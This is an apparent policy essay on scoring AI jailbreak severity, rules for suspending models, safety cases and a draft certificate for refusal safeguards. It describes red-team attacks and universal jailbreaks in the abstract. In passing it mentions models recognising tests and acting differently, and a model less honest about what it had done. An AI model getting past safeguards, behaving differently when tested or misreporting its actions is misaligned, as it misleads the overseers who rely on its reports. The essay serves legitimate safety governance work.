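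Suppose a prompt posted on a public forum gets a model to write an attack on one old flaw in one make of printer. A beginner can use it, but a free tool already does the same job. Now suppose a security company spends $200,000 and discovers a technique that makes the same model do almost any cyber task as if it had no safeguards. Using it takes some skill, and the company keeps it secret. The two might score as follows:

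| Measure | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if | Printer bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | It works for one action or target | It works for unrelated kinds of cyber work | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort | 3 | 1 |
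| Discoverability | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | | | 6 | 7 |

The totals are almost equal, although the second bypass is far more dangerous. Both frameworks avoid this result by giving capability gain special weight. In Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the printer bypass is rated "informational", the lowest of five levels. The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, so the universal bypass is still rated serious even though few people could find it.

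Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the final level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain, and the other three measures would not matter. That score would benefit Anthropic, which published the scale weeks after losing access to its own market. But the principle is sound, because suspending a model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result elsewhere. With the scale, the two sides would also have had to argue about whether Fable gave attackers anything new, which was the right question.

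When severity is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it just before then would have been severe, while one that revealed it today would score zero because every security scanner already looks for it.

The drawback of scoring a bypass by capability gain is that one developer's weak safeguards can lower the scores for jailbreaks of other developers' models. Suppose a careless company releases a model that writes sophisticated malware for anyone who asks. A bypass that makes a careful company's model write equally good malware would then score zero. Every later bypass might look harmless compared with the models already released, even as the help available to attackers steadily improved.

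Neither framework is ready to decide whether a model stays on the market. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum called its version 1.0 an initial release and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime. So in early December, governments and developers still had no settled standard, and the drafts covered only cyber jailbreaks. A scale for biological weapons would need different measures, because an attacker cannot turn advice about a pathogen into a weapon by running a script.

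### Three rules for withdrawal

Anthropic was right to object that withdrawing a model whenever anyone finds a bypass would stop frontier developers from releasing new models at all. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in nearly every system it has tested thoroughly, and narrow ones are even more common. By FAR.AI's figures, $58 would have been enough to find a bypass and force Grok 4.5 off the market. Such a rule would still be the simplest option, because officials would not have to judge how serious a bypass was, and it would give developers a strong reason to strengthen their safeguards before release.

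It would also discourage people from reporting what they find. A researcher might hesitate to report a minor flaw if doing so would shut down a service used by millions of people, while a competitor would have a reason to look for one. Most AI companies already exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. After the suspension, Anthropic set up a programme that lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable and publish it once they have agreed the timing with the company. The programme does not pay them or cover biological weapons.

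A severity threshold would reserve withdrawal for bypasses that give attackers substantial new help. As in Learned Hand's test of carelessness, the question is whether the harm that a suspension would prevent each day outweighs its daily cost:

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the daily probability of an attack that would not happen without the bypass, $L$ is the loss from that attack, and $C$ is the daily cost of suspending the model. Suppose a suspension costs $20 million a day, including the harm to defenders who can no longer use the model. If the bypass adds a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a $1 billion attack, the suspension prevents an expected loss of only $100,000 a day. If the bypass adds a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a $100 billion attack, the suspension prevents an expected loss of $100 million a day and is justified. When weaker models give the same help, $\Delta p$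 is close to zero, so even an enormous $L$ cannot justify a suspension.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, so a scale with a few broad levels is more practical. Deciding who assigns the score is harder. The developer wants a low score, a rival may want a high one, and officials may be in a dispute with the company. An independent tester could run Amazon's tasks on Fable and several weaker models, probably within days. Anthropic claimed to have checked other models by the evening of the directive.

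Under the third rule, the developer would lose permission to offer the model only if it missed a deadline for repairing a bypass. This fits Sacks's account, in which the problem was Anthropic's refusal to act. Anthropic announced its repair 18 days after the directive. A 14-day deadline starting on 12 June would have cut the suspension to about four days, and a 30-day deadline would have avoided it, assuming Anthropic had worked as quickly while keeping its customers.

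Even with a deadline for repairs, attackers can keep using a severe bypass while the developer works on it, and a developer rushing to meet the deadline may block only the reported wording or make the model refuse far too much. The developer will also tend to add a classifier rather than retrain the model, because retraining and testing take longer. Somebody therefore has to check that the repair covers variations of the technique and count how many legitimate requests it blocks.

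| Rule | Amazon's bypass, if Anthropic is right | A universal bypass that gives attackers major new help |
|---|---|---|
| Any bypass | The developer withdraws the model | The developer withdraws the model |
| Severity threshold | The model stays available | The developer withdraws the model once someone has scored the bypass |
| Repair deadline | The model stays available if the developer repairs it in time | Attackers can use the bypass until the repair or the deadline |

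The best approach would combine the last two rules, with severity determining the deadline. A developer might have a month to repair a minor bypass and a week to repair a serious one. If a bypass could lead to mass casualties, the developer would have to disable the affected abilities immediately. Disabling abilities is often better than withdrawing the whole model. Anthropic could have sent all of Fable's cyber requests to an older model while it trained the new classifier, and kept Fable available for all other requests.

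None of these rules can reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### "De facto licensing" and emergency powers

The suspension also affected companies that had not received an order. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who was taking part. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

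*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. The June executive order had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, and in August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. According to the Center, the export controls worked as a threat to any company that declined to cooperate. It warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model, hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor he had invested in, or demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release.

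There is no proof that the administration did any of those things, and OpenAI did agree to the limited preview. But a company whose main rival has just lost a product overnight is not in a strong position to refuse. Developers also had no published standard to meet, which was Londoño's complaint about Fable's suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which is sceptical of government intervention in releases, says any intervention should at least follow a predictable process.

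Critics of the suspension still see a need for emergency powers. Thezvi, who considers the case against Fable absurd, thinks the White House must be able to demand that a company take a model offline when there is a good reason. He thinks the White House deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. Anthropic's proposals include a power to block models, and the Center for American Progress supports a temporary one, provided the government discloses its use and courts can review it.

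The argument for such a power is that officials may have to act before anyone can establish the facts. If officials suspect from intelligence that a hostile group is using a universal jailbreak to attack hospitals, people could die during a two-week wait for a severity score, and they may be unable to publish their evidence without revealing how they got it. An unnecessary suspension of a day or two would usually do much less harm than a successful attack on hospitals.

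That argument weakens as a suspension continues, because testers have time to examine the bypass. So the length of an emergency order matters as much as the power to issue one. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders for imminent catastrophic risks could last more than twice as long as Fable's suspension. A seven-day limit would have given the government until 19 June to show that Fable helped attackers more than Opus 4.8 did. Any extension would have required evidence, which a judge could examine in private if necessary.

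## What a workable certificate would contain

Anthropic and the government might have settled their dispute over Fable sooner if they had agreed before release what its safeguards had to prevent and what would count as evidence that they did. A safety case is a document that sets this out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised, challengeable arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A certifier could then check the developer's reasoning as well as attack its model.

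### From hours of attack to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for an invented developer whose model could seriously help a novice cause large-scale harm if nothing stopped it. The developer protects the model with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and payments to people who report jailbreaks. It then estimates how much these safeguards reduce the danger:

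1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely ways of causing the harm.
2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each attacker has managed after each hour, and grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for obstacles it measured separately. A second team, for example, finds out how long it takes to open a new account after a ban.
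4. An "uplift model" converts the attackers' extra time into expected harm.

The uplift model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Suppose novices make $a$ attempts a year, each success does damage $D$, $f(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ with and without the model in the world, and the difference is the harm the model adds. The red team's results enter through a second equation:

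$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number a novice makes per month, and $E(r)$ is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. A novice can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and some will give up before then.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 novices a year try to carry out an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Ninety give up after three months, and ten carry on for a year. Without AI, the persistent ten each have a 0.1% chance of success and the others have none. An unprotected model raises a novice's chance to 1% after three months and 5% after a year. The red team finds that each month of useful work with the safeguarded model requires another three months of evading safeguards. The persistent novices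 therefore do three months of useful work in a year, which gives each of them a 1% chance. The others do less than a month of useful work, which we assume is too little to succeed.

| | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.01 | $10 million |
| Unprotected model | 1.4 | $1.4 billion |
| Safeguarded model | 0.1 | $100 million |

The safeguarded model adds $90 million of expected harm a year. The developer may release the model only if that amount is below a threshold the developer has already set.

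The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. The expected harm took three months to pass the threshold, because novices needed time to use the model's help. This reasoning suits biology better than cybersecurity, where an attacker with a jailbreak might do serious damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

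### What the calculation leaves to judgement

If 50 of the 100 novices, rather than ten, would persist for a year, the added harm rises to $450 million a year, even though the red team's results are the same. No test of a model can measure how many people would try, how many would persist, or how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues rely on "expert assessment" to support several of the main claims in their case, including that the test requests are representative and that the estimates are cautious. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values.

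The case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it does not address a well-funded criminal group. A certifier would also want new evidence for the case's argument that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but testers have since seen models recognise tests and act differently.

Someone also has to choose the threshold for severe harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The FRONTIER Act starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, so a model that passes under OpenAI's definition could fail under the bill's.

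These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for expected harm, but not to abandon the calculation. A certifier that says seven hours of resistance is enough has also guessed how patient attackers are, but leaves that guess unstated. A safety case makes the guess explicit, so a second panel of experts can give its own estimate.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

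*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review in detail. Someone from outside the training team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every affected run.

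A certifier could borrow the dissent report and the plan for invalidated cases. But OpenAI wrote the proposal mainly to stop AI agents from escaping or misbehaving during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it does not cover deployment. A training run could satisfy the proposal and still produce a model that helps users with weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

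OpenAI's executives, who also have products to sell, still decide how much risk is acceptable. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce this and what governments would do. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, and its chief scientist acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

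### What aviation and medicine can lend

Amodei wants regulators to treat frontier models as they treat aircraft. American aviation law separates three questions that would be easy to confuse in a certificate of refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves a design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. If a defect appears later, the FAA can order owners to inspect or repair every affected aircraft by a deadline.

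For a model, the first step would be testing a defined version. The second would be checking that customers receive that version, using the hashes and secure hardware already described. The third would be finding and repairing new weaknesses for as long as the model stayed in service.

However, an airliner design can stay in production for decades, while a developer may change a classifier every week. Even aviation regulators have failed to keep up with a software change. Boeing made a flight-control system on the 737 MAX more powerful late in development, and the FAA's safety assessment did not fully account for the change. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019.

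Aircraft engineers can calculate how often parts will fail by chance, and regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Such calculations do not work when attackers are looking for the failures.

Medicines regulators have more experience of approving products before anyone knows all the risks. A trial of a few thousand patients may miss a side effect that harms one in 50,000, so companies must keep monitoring a drug's safety after approval. In the United States, they have 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An AI developer likewise may not find every failure before release, since millions of users will try far more prompts than any tester.

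A patient who reacts badly to a drug usually sees a doctor, who can report it, but someone who has extracted instructions for a weapon will hide the fact. A developer that waited for reports might first learn of a failure from an attack, so it has to search for failures by paying people to find jailbreaks and investigating suspicious accounts. The danger can also change much faster than a drug's, because a jailbreak posted on Monday may have thousands of users by Tuesday.

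### A draft certificate

In this example, a company called Tarn offers a closed model, Tarn 4, and a certifier called Beck has tested it. Tarn and Beck are invented, and every date and number in the certificate is illustrative.

| Line | What the certificate says |
|---|---|
| System covered | Tarn 4, version of 1 March 2027, as ordinary account holders use it through Tarn's app or from their own software. An annex lists and hashes the weights, classifiers, blocking thresholds, system prompt, reasoning settings, tools and routing rules. The certificate excludes fine-tuned copies and Tarn's separate service for vetted security companies. |
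| Dangerous domains | Biological weapons, and attacks on computers that the user has no right to enter. Help counts as dangerous only if published sources and open-weight models did not offer equivalent help on the test date. |
| Attack budget | In each domain, ten experts for 80 hours each and $50,000 of computing for automated attacks. The experts have read Tarn's refusal policy. They may not fine-tune the model, because customers can't. |
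| Required result | Full system: no universal jailbreak within the budget. Trained model with classifiers off: at least 20 expert hours before the first universal jailbreak. |
| Result found | Full system: none. Trained model: 41 hours in biology and 26 in cyber. |
| Wrongful-refusal limit | 3% in each domain, with 95% confidence. Working biologists and network defenders wrote 1,000 legitimate requests for each. Tarn 4 refused 21 in biology and 17 in cyber. |
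| Evidence inspected | The refusal policy, training logs, a random 5% of the refusal examples, checkpoints from before and after refusal training, Tarn's safety case and a dissent report. Assurance level 2 of 4. Beck also lists what it asked for and did not receive. |
| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or earlier if a listed event requires a retest. |
| Monitoring duties | Tarn pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, investigates suspicious accounts, reports any severe bypass to Beck within 72 hours, and publishes its wrongful-refusal rate every month. |
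| Signatories | Beck's lead assessor signs the findings. Tarn's chief executive signs a statement that the annex is complete and the records are genuine. |

The safety case should determine how many hours each expert gets to test the safeguards. Suppose Tarn's case assumes that a novice needs at least 60 hours to get past them. A test that gave each expert 20 hours could not support that assumption, however many experts took part. Beck gave each expert 80 hours, which does support it if experts are at least as fast as novices and nobody shares a working jailbreak.

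The result with classifiers off is what makes this a certificate of refusal training as well as of the full product.

The wrongful-refusal limit allows for luck in the choice of requests. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ requests draws a refusal, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\hat{p}+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 21 refusals in 1,000, this gives 2.8%, so Tarn passes. For 26 refusals, it gives 3.4%, and Tarn would fail even though the rate in the sample was only 2.6%, below the 3% limit.

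Access on the scale Beck needs is becoming more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data when an assessment requires them. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will not certify how the public product refuses requests.

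The agreements also limit what the assessors may publish. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers need to know what the assessor could not check, which is the purpose of both Beck's list of missing evidence and Apollo's right to explain such gaps.

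Tarn's chief executive signs separately because Beck cannot find every hidden routing rule or undisclosed service. Tarn is responsible if the annex is false, and Beck is responsible if it graded the answers carelessly.

Neither of them should choose the pass mark. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could write common tests, but unless a government approved the pass mark, the companies would be setting their own.

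### When the certifier should test again

A six-month expiry date sets the longest interval between tests. Some events should bring the next one forward:

| Event | What the certifier repeats |
|---|---|
| New weights | Every test for a new model, or a fixed set of prompts and a shorter attack for a small safety update |
| A changed classifier or blocking threshold | Attacks on the full system, and the wrongful-refusal test |
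| New tools, such as a web browser | Long sessions in which the model acts as an agent |
| Fine-tuning access for customers | Fine-tuning attacks up to the limits of the service, to support a budgeted claim about durability |
| A bypass rated severe on an agreed scale | Variations on the technique after the repair, and the wrongful-refusal test |

A certificate for one model cannot cover its successor, because the successor may behave worse. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra was.

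OpenAI already has a similar rule for its own documents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, the company considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Those conditions would not cover an update that left a model just as capable but less likely to refuse.

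The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If every change to the weights cancelled the certificate, that developer would have to choose between staying certified and fixing the model promptly.

Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, so the maker can carry them out without applying again. Beck could similarly let Tarn retrain on new jailbreaks each day, provided Tarn ran a fixed test and recorded a new hash each time.

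Beck should compare each update with the version it certified, because small losses add up. Suppose an update requires a retest only if it lowers the rate of safe responses by at least half a percentage point. If Tarn compared each version only with the previous one, six updates that each lowered the rate by 0.4 points would lower it by 2.4 points in total without triggering a retest.

### Who answers for a modified model

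Suppose Tarn starts offering fine-tuning, and a bank trains a copy of Tarn 4 on its customers' letters. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a customer like the bank may know too little about the original model to recognise the risk it has created, while a developer like Tarn cannot foresee what every customer will do. Governments could put duties on the bank or on Tarn, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. Williams and colleagues expect rules for the original developer to be necessary, and would add targeted duties for customers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

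Aviation regulators make whoever modifies an aircraft responsible for the change. A company that converts passenger jets to carry freight needs separate approval for the conversion, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest of the design. This works because few companies convert airliners and regulators know who they are, but thousands of businesses may fine-tune a popular AI model.

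In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission tried to identify the important modifications. Under its rough test, a business that modifies a model takes on the duties of the model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The test may be sensible for finding businesses that have made a model much more capable, but it is a poor way to find those that have weakened its refusals, because that can take very little training.

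For a closed model, each party should be responsible for what it controls. Tarn sets the limits on fine-tuning and can test each copy, so it should answer for the limits and the tests. The bank should answer for the data it supplies and any tools it connects. The bank's copy should carry no certificate until it passes the retest. If a bank employee disguises harmful training data as customer letters, the employee and perhaps the bank are to blame, but Tarn still has to shut the copy down because nobody else can.

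A business that only writes its own system prompt may get weaker refusals, even though it has not changed the weights. Beck should therefore test Tarn 4 both with Tarn's system prompt and with none, and certify the worse result for business customers.

### The lines an open-weight release could not fill

If Tarn published the weights of Tarn 4, it could still complete some of the certificate. Beck could record a hash of the weights, name the dangerous domains, measure wrongful refusals and inspect the training records. Outsiders could also repeat many of the tests more easily.

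The certificate could not fully describe the system it covers, because each user decides whether to run a classifier and what system prompt to write. Beck could report how the original weights responded to hostile prompts, but could not give the required result for the full system. The attack budget would now have to include fine-tuning, and Tarn could not enforce any limit on it.

Tarn could not carry out most of its monitoring duties either. It would have no record of what people asked their own copies and no accounts to ban. It could pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and publish a repaired version, but nobody would have to install it. Careful users would know from the expiry date when the test results had become too old to trust, but everyone else could go on running the model. Tarn's chief executive could sign for the original file but not for any modified copy.

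A hospital that downloaded the original weights and checked the hash could still use the results to judge how the model would respond to its staff. To protect against an attacker, Beck would have to require a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss instead of a refusal result.
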